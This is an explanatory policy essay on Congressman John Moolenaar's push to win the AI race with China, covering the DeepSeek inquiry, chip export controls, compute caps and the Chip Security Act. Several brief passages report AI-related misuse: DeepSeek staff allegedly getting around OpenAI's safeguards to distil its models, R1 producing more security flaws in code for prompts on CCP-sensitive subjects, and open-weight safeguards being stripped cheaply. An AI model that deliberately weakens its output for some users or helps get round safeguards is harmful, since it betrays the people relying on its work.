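# John Moolenaar's Case That America Must Win the AI Race with China

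## The DeepSeek inquiry and the case on data, from 2024

John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, chairs the US House Select Committee on China, which investigates how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) competes with the United States. He argues that artificial intelligence is the central technology of a new Cold War and that the United States must keep a decisive lead in it. He entered the House in 2015 and took over the committee in April 2024, after its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, left Congress. The House creates select committees for particular tasks. This one can hold hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas and recommend policy, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. A member who wants a law has to introduce the bill personally and persuade a standing committee to take it up, so Moolenaar has worked largely through reports, letters and publicity.

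Moolenaar won re-election in November 2026 with 61% of the vote, but his time as chairman will end in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. The China committee itself may not survive. Each new Congress has to reauthorise it, and the majority's leaders make that decision, as Moolenaar acknowledged on 10 November in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026). Semafor has reported that some Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee want to scrap the China committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, has said he will discuss the matter with incoming committee leaders. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar argues for keeping it by pointing to its bipartisan record and the urgency of the competition over AI.

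### Chips, weights and copying

Developers train an AI model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the processing power those chips supply. Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic told the Senate that compute, energy and talent are the critical resources for AI, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in the question, but the think tank CNAS (2026) also describes a large and growing Chinese deficit in compute, and attributes it to export controls. Export controls are US government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, here advanced chips and chipmaking tools, to named countries or buyers.

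Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models, the most capable of their time, on servers they control, and sell access to the models. Many Chinese developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without its weights. A developer puts questions to someone else's model and trains a new one on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch and requires only an account.

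### DeepSeek's R1

AI moved to the centre of Moolenaar's work in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou founded two years earlier, released R1. The model works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek offered it free in an app, published the weights, and claimed that training had cost $5.6 million, far less than American competitors spent. Technology shares fell sharply. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. President Trump called DeepSeek's progress a "good" thing and a wake-up call for American industry, according to Claims Journal (2025).

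Moolenaar was more alarmed. That same month he and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the administration about chip smuggling through Singapore, and on 16 April they published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. He called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). *DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with an unnamed American executive's estimate that the US lead in AI is "closer to three months" than to eighteen.

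The House Select Committee on China's evidence that the state is involved in DeepSeek consists mostly of associations. The committee concluded from Chinese corporate filings that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company alongside his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It added that DeepSeek sits in a state-subsidised technology corridor and has ties to a state-backed laboratory, and that Liang's former teacher has done research with military uses. None of this amounts to state ownership. The evidence for the committee's four main findings varies a good deal, so each is best treated separately.

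### What the committee found

The best-documented charge concerns user data. DeepSeek's app collects chat histories, device details and typing rhythms, and the company's privacy policy acknowledges that it sends the data to China. The House Select Committee on China also tied the traffic to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Its evidence was that the security firm Feroot had found code linking DeepSeek's web login page to China Mobile. The code shows a connection, but not what data passes through it. The committee's summary states as fact that the app funnels Americans' data through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, but deep in the report the committee wrote that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Other researchers found that the app sent much of its data without meaningful encryption, which would make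 it easier for anyone to intercept, not only the Chinese state. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

The committee's finding on censorship is solid, but its publicity exaggerated it. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek refused to answer 85% of them, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The committee's report correctly presented this as a share of politically sensitive topics, but its press release said "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", which would include answers on non-political subjects. Rules that Beijing issued in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". DeepSeek complies through filters that delete answers in the app and through biases trained into the model. Unlike the filters,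 the biases remain when others download the weights and run the model themselves.

The House Select Committee on China relied on American companies for its evidence of distillation. OpenAI told it in writing that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. Industry leaders expressed "high confidence" that such copying had occurred. The committee described aliases and dozens of accounts bought through international banking channels, and judged distillation "highly likely". The allegations are specific and come from people who could see the account logs, but those people are also DeepSeek's competitors, and the committee published only an extract from OpenAI's letter. There is some support from other sources. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked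 to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that independent reporting had since corroborated its finding.

DeepSeek denies the central claim. Its researchers told reviewers for *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained text those models had written. The evidence also does not fully support the committee's word "unlawful". The only rule the committee quoted against distillation is a clause in OpenAI's terms of use, which is a contract. The aliases might support a separate charge of fraud.

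The finding on chips is the weakest as an accusation of lawbreaking. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia processors: 30,000 H20s, and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted". The word "currently" matters because most of these chips were once legal to sell in China. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to stay under American limits, and could lawfully sell the H800 there until October 2023 and the H20 until days before the report came out. The A100s match a cluster that High-Flyer built in 2021, before the controls existed. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, have no obvious lawful explanation.

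As evidence of smuggling, the committee noted that Singapore accounts for a significant portion of Nvidia's sales on paper, but chips shipped there bring in less than 2% of its revenue. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter" and that its Singapore customers have products delivered elsewhere, including the United States and Taiwan, but not China. The sales figures are consistent with both explanations. Singaporean police had raided 22 locations, and prosecutors had charged three men. The committee said the case involved illegal exports to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline it cited in a footnote refers to fraud charges that media had linked to Nvidia chips.

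Later evidence partly supports Moolenaar's case and partly weakens it. In January 2026 he wrote to the Commerce Secretary about internal Nvidia records his committee had obtained, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) used them to show that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. According to the same records, the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s. The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could complete that in less than twelve days. The training run that alarmed Washington therefore did not need smuggled chips, though DeepSeek may have used them for other research.

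### From a server in China to the Chinese state

Moolenaar's argument about data does not depend on China Mobile. DeepSeek stores what Americans type into its app, such as a medical worry or a draft contract, on servers in China. The country's cybersecurity and intelligence laws require companies there to share data with the authorities when told to. He concludes that DeepSeek could not refuse, whatever its founders might prefer, and that Americans should therefore treat anything they type as available to the Chinese state.

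This is a sound argument about exposure, and its first steps rest on DeepSeek's own policy and on published Chinese law. But it does not establish that anyone in the Chinese government has read an American's chats, and the committee cited no instance of this. Moolenaar nonetheless announced in a press release that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". A practice described in a public privacy policy is hardly covert, and the committee presented a legal power to obtain data from the company as an established transfer to the Party.

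The argument also applies only to people who use DeepSeek's app or website and developers who send queries to its servers, not to a company that downloads the weights and runs them on machines in the United States. Weights are a file of numbers, and only the software running them can send data anywhere. Some businesses even choose Chinese models for privacy. Lohn (2026) testified that major American companies use them because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI.

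The model's behaviour does carry over to the downloadable version, where Promptfoo also saw the political slant. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own computer and asked it to write software. When a prompt mentioned subjects the CCP is likely to find sensitive, the chance of severe security flaws in the code rose by up to 50%. Moolenaar quoted the result in his January letter and concluded that a Chinese-controlled AI alters its output for people it identifies as the Party's enemies. The flaws are a problem for a company relying on the code whatever their cause, which CrowdStrike could not determine. Deliberate sabotage would produce this pattern, but so might a side effect of training a model to treat certain words as problematic.

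### The No Adversarial AI Act and the push on private companies

*DeepSeek Unmasked* recommended, among other measures, a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi turned that recommendation into the No Adversarial AI Act, which they introduced in June 2025. Under the bill, a council that screens federal purchases for supply-chain threats would keep a public list of AI systems from foreign adversaries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Executive agencies could not buy or use a system on the list, though they could make exceptions for research and testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work. A developer could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls it. The bill would not restrict private companies' use of AI. Because the ban depends on who made the model, it would cover an agency running DeepSeek's weights on its own computers,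 where the concern about data going to Chinese servers does not apply.

The bill has not passed. Moolenaar was still writing "if passed" on 19 October 2026, in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), and none of the bills he had sponsored in this Congress had become law by 29 November, according to Votewiser's *John R. Moolenaar MI Republican Representative*. The bill lapses when the Congress ends in January. The October statement welcomed a Department of Homeland Security order that does part of what the bill would do, barring DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies. The bill would also cover other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, whose model a US government website was using in September to help people search proposed regulations.

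By then, Moolenaar had turned his attention to private companies. On 18 November he reposted a message from his committee's account: "The Trump Administration is right to pursue this policy." The message also warned about users who reach "these models through Chinese servers". Judging by its timing and subject, the policy was probably a plan that Reuters described the same week, but the administration has not confirmed the plan. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar told Reuters that disclosure was "an important step".

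If that is the policy, the reasoning about servers doesn't support it well. Reuters's main example of a company that would have to disclose was Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, with the data kept separate. Moolenaar seems aware of this problem, since he added that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

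He set out those risks on 20 November, in a joint report with Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee. The two committees had started work in April with letters to American companies, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compared Chinese models to cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment. Rural phone carriers bought that equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect businesses to build on models that are cheap now and find them costly to leave, and they point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The comparison is imperfect, since a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running that version even if the developer never releases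 another. But updates and licence terms do matter to businesses. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks such traffic, were Chinese.

The chairmen's other worry was hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, nearly as well as an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Zhipu model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute, and a notice on Airbnb's website would not prevent that.

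## The framework of June 2025 and the AI Action Plan

On 25 June 2025, ten weeks after publishing the DeepSeek report, Moolenaar set out the general argument behind it when he opened a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (also called the China committee). *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of that hearing. Two days after the hearing, he sent the Commerce Department a list of policies to go with the argument, and within a month the White House published its own AI strategy.

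### The opening statement

Moolenaar argues that the country that leads in AI may well determine the future balance of power. He says the United States now leads in talent, research and infrastructure but is under "relentless pressure", and that China is catching up partly by stealing American intellectual property and smuggling American chips. The United States must therefore lead in AI's "development, protection, and deployment", he concludes, or the CCP will use American inventions against it.

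Moolenaar gave evidence only for the claim about taking technology. His example was DeepSeek, and he stated as fact that it had used distilled American models, which his own report had called "highly likely". One of his witnesses, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. Moolenaar said that AI would shape the economy, the military and diplomacy, but did not explain how a lead in AI models turns into military or diplomatic power. He also did not measure the American lead or how fast it was shrinking.

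The gap matters because Moolenaar's policies depend on different parts of his argument. If China advances mainly by taking American technology, protecting that technology will slow it down, but the more China achieves through its own work, the less protection can do. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who also testified, told Moolenaar that export controls were extremely important but would not be sufficient, because the Chinese would get better over time.

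Moolenaar compared the contest to both the space race and the Cold War, which favour different policies. The space race had a finish line, and the United States reached the Moon first by building faster, not by keeping rocket parts from the Soviet Union. The Cold War lasted decades and involved denying technology to the other side. Most of Moolenaar's proposals fit the Cold War comparison. When he asked Mahnken what could be learned from the old controls on nuclear technology, Mahnken replied that they had slowed the spread of weapons pretty well because the technology was well defined and few people held it. Advanced chips come close to meeting those conditions because a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. AI models do not meet them, since developers publish many models and competitors can distil others.

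### What partners would have to accept

On 27 June 2025, Moolenaar sent a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He praised President Trump's recent deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and proposed eight conditions for this and similar deals. He called the resulting framework an "America First AI Policy", but most of it concerns American chips in other countries.

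Two of the conditions required partners to give something in return for access. Rich partners such as the UAE would invest dollar for dollar in American infrastructure, and others might help replace China in the supply chain by mining rare earths or making components. Partners would also have to side with America over China, which is a lot to ask of a government that does business with both. They would refuse to support Chinese military agreements or bases, adopt export controls equivalent to America's, and screen investment in both directions. Moolenaar wanted all the UAE's sovereign wealth funds and private investors to stay out of China's AI and chip industries. Otherwise, a country could buy American chips while financing the Chinese companies that compete with them.

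Another condition would bar Chinese chips and equipment from advanced data centres that use American technology, and would bar Chinese companies and citizens from entering these sites or using them remotely. The ban on remote use addresses a gap in export controls, which govern where a chip goes. A Chinese developer can rent time on a chip in another country and train a model over the internet without importing anything. Commerce addressed this gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule against remote access by Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Moolenaar said China had exploited the loophole for years.

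The letter also asks for strict cyber, physical and personnel security at overseas sites, including tamper-evident cameras, to prevent theft. Moolenaar went further on model weights: he wanted developers to train all frontier models inside the United States and keep the weights physically and legally under American control. Taken literally, this would stop an American company from publishing the weights of a frontier model. It might also stop the company from running its best model in a European data centre, because the servers there would need a copy of the weights.

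### The limits on compute

Moolenaar's other conditions limit how much computing power goes abroad. *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), a summary from the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives the simplest version. No more than 49% of advanced American compute could be overseas, and no more than 10% could be in countries that are not treaty allies. If countries without a treaty, such as the UAE, took the full 10%, up to 39% could go to allies such as Japan and Britain.

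The letter sent to Lutnick sets different limits. The 49% cap applies to each hyperscaler, meaning a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that runs very large data centres. Chips that a foreign operator buys for its own data centre would not count towards it. The 10% cap applies to each non-allied country separately and measures its share of the world's compute for training frontier models. Under the letter, the UAE and India could each host 10%, while under the summary they would share 10% with all other non-allied countries. The letter's 10% cap also excludes compute used only to run models. If all frontier training took place in the United States, as Moolenaar asks elsewhere in the letter, American developers would have no training abroad for this cap to limit.

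In both versions, growth abroad depends on growth at home. A company with 51 units in the United States could have 49 overseas, but one with only 40 at home could have no more than 38. Power limits growth at home. Beall told the hearing that the United States had a significant energy shortfall, which tempts companies to build where they can get electricity sooner. He thought building abroad was probably good in the near term, provided that American companies controlled the sites.

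Moolenaar also wanted agreements to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. Suppose a chip on sale this year does one unit of work per second and its successor does two. A country allowed 500,000 chips a year gets 500,000 units this year and a million under the same agreement once the successor arrives. If the limit were 500,000 units, the country could buy only 250,000 of the new chips. A fixed limit becomes steadily tighter relative to what developers need, however, so governments would have to keep renegotiating it or express it as a share. Moolenaar used a share when he applied the idea to China two months later, proposing to hold its total AI compute to 10% of America's, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025).

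### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Moolenaar's remaining condition is location verification, a technical check that would show the city or state where a chip is. None of the other limits would work unless officials knew where the chips were. Manufacturers would also have to tell Commerce if someone tampered with a chip or diverted it to China.

The usual proposal relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen would take about 60 milliseconds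 to answer a server in Dubai, too long for it to pass as a chip located nearby.

The method has weaknesses. A slow network can make a chip that hasn't been moved seem far away. If thieves extract the key, another machine can respond in the chip's place. An offline chip can't respond, which might mean that it was smuggled or just that its owner keeps the data centre off the internet for security. Even a perfect check shows only where the chip is, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip from abroad and can't replace a rule on remote access.

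The Chip Security Act is meant to put such checks into law. Moolenaar told the hearing that he had introduced it "along with many others". Bill Huizenga, another Michigan Republican, is the lead sponsor, and Moolenaar was one of six original cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. His original bill gave exporters 180 days to fit chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

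The House version has become weaker since then. By August 2025, draft text from the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and required only technology that was "feasible and appropriate". The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 no longer requires location verification. It requires a "chip security mechanism", and Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting inspectors could move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and random or short-notice visits would largely address it. Supporters still describe the bill as a location requirement, as the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* did after the committee's vote.

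The chip industry's objections go beyond whether tracking is possible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, the bill's lead Democrat, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Privacy is another concern, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that checks based on timing protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance.

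The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and its best chance is to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July senators planned to add it to their version of the defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiators were due to produce a final text in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according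 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the final text omits them, Congress would have to pass them separately before its term ends in January.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Two of its three signatories, Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, had been copied on Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick, though that does not show that he influenced the plan. Like Moolenaar, the plan describes AI development as a contest that one side will win, stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it "just like we won the space race".

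The AI Action Plan gives a slightly different reason than Moolenaar does for why winning matters. It predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, so the contest is partly over how many people and countries use American AI. Moolenaar also wants American AI to spread, but he worries more about who controls the most powerful computers.

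The innovation pillar, one of the plan's three, is largely about deregulation. It directs federal agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding how much AI-related money to give it. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state laws interfere with its work. But the White House said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. The plan relies on financial pressure and does not propose preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. None of Moolenaar's eight conditions deals with deregulation or state AI laws.

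The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, power and chip factories. It would also keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure, much as Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese equipment out of data centres abroad.

The AI Action Plan assigns several tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI would test Chinese frontier models for censorship and CCP talking points, extending the kind of work Moolenaar's committee had done on DeepSeek. It would also help agencies evaluate AI systems, work with developers to protect their models from theft, and support research into how models work and how to control them.

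Moolenaar and the White House agree most in the plan's pillar on diplomacy and security. The administration wanted to deny adversaries the most advanced chips and asked Commerce to work with industry on location verification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also sought closer monitoring of buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion. Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* adds that the administration proposed new controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines. The plan is a set of recommendations, so chipmakers would face no tracking requirement until Commerce or Congress created one, although Defense One (2025) wrote that the plan "imposes tracking requirements".

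### Exports against limits

The same pillar contains an export drive that is hard to reconcile with Moolenaar's limits. AGORA's archive copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for exporting American hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". According to the plan, failing to meet their demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. The deals would have to meet American security standards, but the plan does not limit how much compute a partner could have.

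If the limits in Moolenaar's summary were in force and the UAE and Saudi Arabia together already hosted 10% of American compute, Washington would have to turn India down or wait for capacity elsewhere to grow, even if India offered to meet every security condition. The administration fears that India would buy from China instead, while Moolenaar fears that partners will become "independent centers of frontier AI development" and limit what the United States can do. A security inspection would not remove that risk, since a partner could guard its data centres well and still build a competing model.

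The framework and the plan also conflict over model weights. The White House wanted America to have leading open-weight models because they could become global standards, but it let developers choose whether to release their weights. Moolenaar's condition on frontier weights would take that choice away for the most capable models.

At the hearing Moolenaar had raised the objection that controls might slow the spread of American AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the United States could deny chips to China and still build a global platform if data centres abroad were secure enough. His answer is a good defence of the conditions on access and security, but it does not explain why a secure data centre in a friendly country should count against a quota. Location verification fits more easily into the export drive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that it would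 let Commerce approve more sales without allowing more smuggling. The bill's sponsors seem to share that aim, because a July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), opens with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI.

In December 2025 Moolenaar cited the plan in a letter to Lutnick opposing the administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to the House Select Committee on China, he argued that "realizing the full potential" of the plan depended on preserving and expanding America's advantage. The plan's aim of denying adversaries the most advanced chips partly supports his argument, though the H200 was by then a generation behind Nvidia's best.

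In the same letter he wrote that China was still far behind in total computing power, and that Huawei might be unable to make its flagship AI chip at scale without foreign factories. If he is right, Huawei could not supply many of the countries that would be refused exports under his limits, at least for now. That weakens the administration's case for exporting as much as possible. It also means that the "relentless pressure" he described in June depended heavily on China's access to foreign chips and factories.

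## Chip sales and copied models, July 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. The administration reversed this decision in July, and Nvidia announced on 14 July that it would apply for licences to resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare earths and said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill.

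In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published, Moolenaar argued that Commerce should instead compare the H20 with what Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers. By that standard it was a very good chip, especially for running models, which depends heavily on memory. He noted that officials expected Huawei to make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies would deploy over 14 million.

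In two speeches on 22 July, Moolenaar conceded that H20 sales spread American technology as a global standard and earn revenue that pays for the next generation of chips, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*. But he put the military risk first. He did not want Americans to look back on a defeat made possible by Chinese AI that used American chips.

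### The floating benchmark

Moolenaar proposed that Commerce tie its limit to Chinese chips instead of American ones. Under this rule, China could buy a chip only if the chip was a "slight technical improvement" on what Chinese companies could already make. On 25 August he sent Lutnick a fuller version, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) also published. Intelligence agencies would assess China's chipmaking every year. Commerce would then set limits on four measures it already uses: processing power, processing power relative to the chip's size, the speed of connections between chips, and the speed of memory.

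Suppose the best chip China makes in quantity scores 100 for processing power and Nvidia's best scores 1,000. If Washington let China buy chips up to half as powerful as Nvidia's best, the limit would be 500, five times the score of China's own best chip. Moolenaar did not say how large a slight improvement is, but a margin of 10% would put his limit at 110. If Nvidia's best chip then doubled to 2,000 and China's rose to 150, the first limit would rise to 1,000 and Moolenaar's to 165.

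He would also cap China's total compute, including imports and domestic production, at 10% of America's. If the United States had 10 million units of compute and China had 700,000, China could import another 300,000. Each chip Huawei made would reduce how much Nvidia could sell there. As Chinese chipmaking improved, China could buy better American chips but fewer of them, unless American compute grew fast enough to offset China's own production.

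According to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, China's armed forces do not need mass-produced chips and could use better ones made in small numbers. That might matter for a weapon that needs a few chips, but training a frontier model takes many thousands.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia and the administration argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, partly through software. The House Select Committee on China reported in 2026 that most Chinese AI companies still rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, while a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives that are incompatible with one another. A company that can keep buying Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's. Huawei then loses both the sale and users who might have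 helped it improve its software.

Moolenaar accepted in his August letter that sales can prolong this reliance. But he pointed out that the buyers also compete with American companies, and that chips even moderately better than China's own would help them against AI developers such as OpenAI and cloud companies such as Microsoft. He also doubted that Chinese developers had an alternative. DeepSeek had tried to train its newest model on Huawei chips at the CCP's insistence, he wrote, and had failed because of persistent technical problems.

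This is a good answer while Huawei is short of chips, but it is weaker over a longer period, because refusing to sell also guarantees Huawei customers at home. Sales may not change Beijing's plans either. In January 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Under the floating benchmark, if the American chip is only slightly better, Beijing loses little by telling companies to buy Huawei's, so the policy would preserve dependence only while Chinese factories could not meet demand.

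### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which exceeds any reasonable reading of "slight improvement." The chip has six times the processing power of those that American rules then permitted, and projections suggested that China could not match it until 2028, according to the Office of Rep. Amo, a House Democrat.

White House officials had reportedly based the decision partly on Huawei's progress. They found that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a similar Nvidia system, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Moolenaar replied in his letter of 12 December, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. This is a drawback because China is short of chips. He added that the 910C's critical components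 came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, and Moolenaar expected American enforcement to end that supply.

The Commerce Department turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would review each application individually, and sales would be subject to volume caps, customer checks and testing in the United States. Moolenaar's committee objected that every H200 sold to China used scarce memory and packaging capacity that American buyers needed.

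Between December and May, Commerce approved shipments of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to data the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Of these, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

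David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said after the decision that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Particle.news' *Congress Demands H200 Export Rationale*. Chinese companies may have wanted the H200 more than Beijing did, since exporters applied to ship over 3.4 million chips. So far, permission to sell has done little to keep China buying American chips and has not led to the surge in sales that Moolenaar feared.

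### Tools, smuggling and rented chips

Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China made its broadest case on 16 April 2026, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. It concluded that China could not field a competitive AI industry without foreign chipmaking tools, American chips and copied American models. The title makes more of the conduct sound illegal than the evidence supports. The committee said it used "steal" in a broad strategic sense that includes some conduct existing law may not cover.

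Chipmaking tools matter most in the long run, since a country that can make advanced chips no longer has to buy or smuggle them. The House Select Committee on China found that China spent $38 billion on tools from the main foreign suppliers in 2024. The most advanced machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, have stayed out of China since the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block them, and China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. But many Chinese factories can buy the previous generation of machines, and China's share of ASML's sales of these rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

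The committee wants to keep the most important chipmaking tools out of China entirely, because officials struggle to track machines once they are inside the country. Controls on American exports alone would not achieve much. Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator told the committee's hearing that China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, but that the American share had fallen from 23% in 2016 to 9% (Alperovitch 2026, *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*).

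The largest smuggling case is the Super Micro prosecution, which concerns servers worth $2.5 billion. Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, told the hearing that the accused had removed serial-number labels with a hair dryer and stuck them on fake servers for inspectors to find. He estimated that tens of thousands to several hundred thousand chips had been obtained illegally. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or a main source of supply.

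The evidence against DeepSeek is also stronger than what the committee had in 2025. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the company had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy, and had probably kept the chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official was unnamed, but a lawful explanation is much harder to find for this accusation than for the earlier ones about H800s and H20s.

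Chinese companies can also get access to advanced chips legally by renting them. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. The project was worth over $2.5 billion, as much as the servers in the Super Micro case, and export controls did not prevent it at the time.

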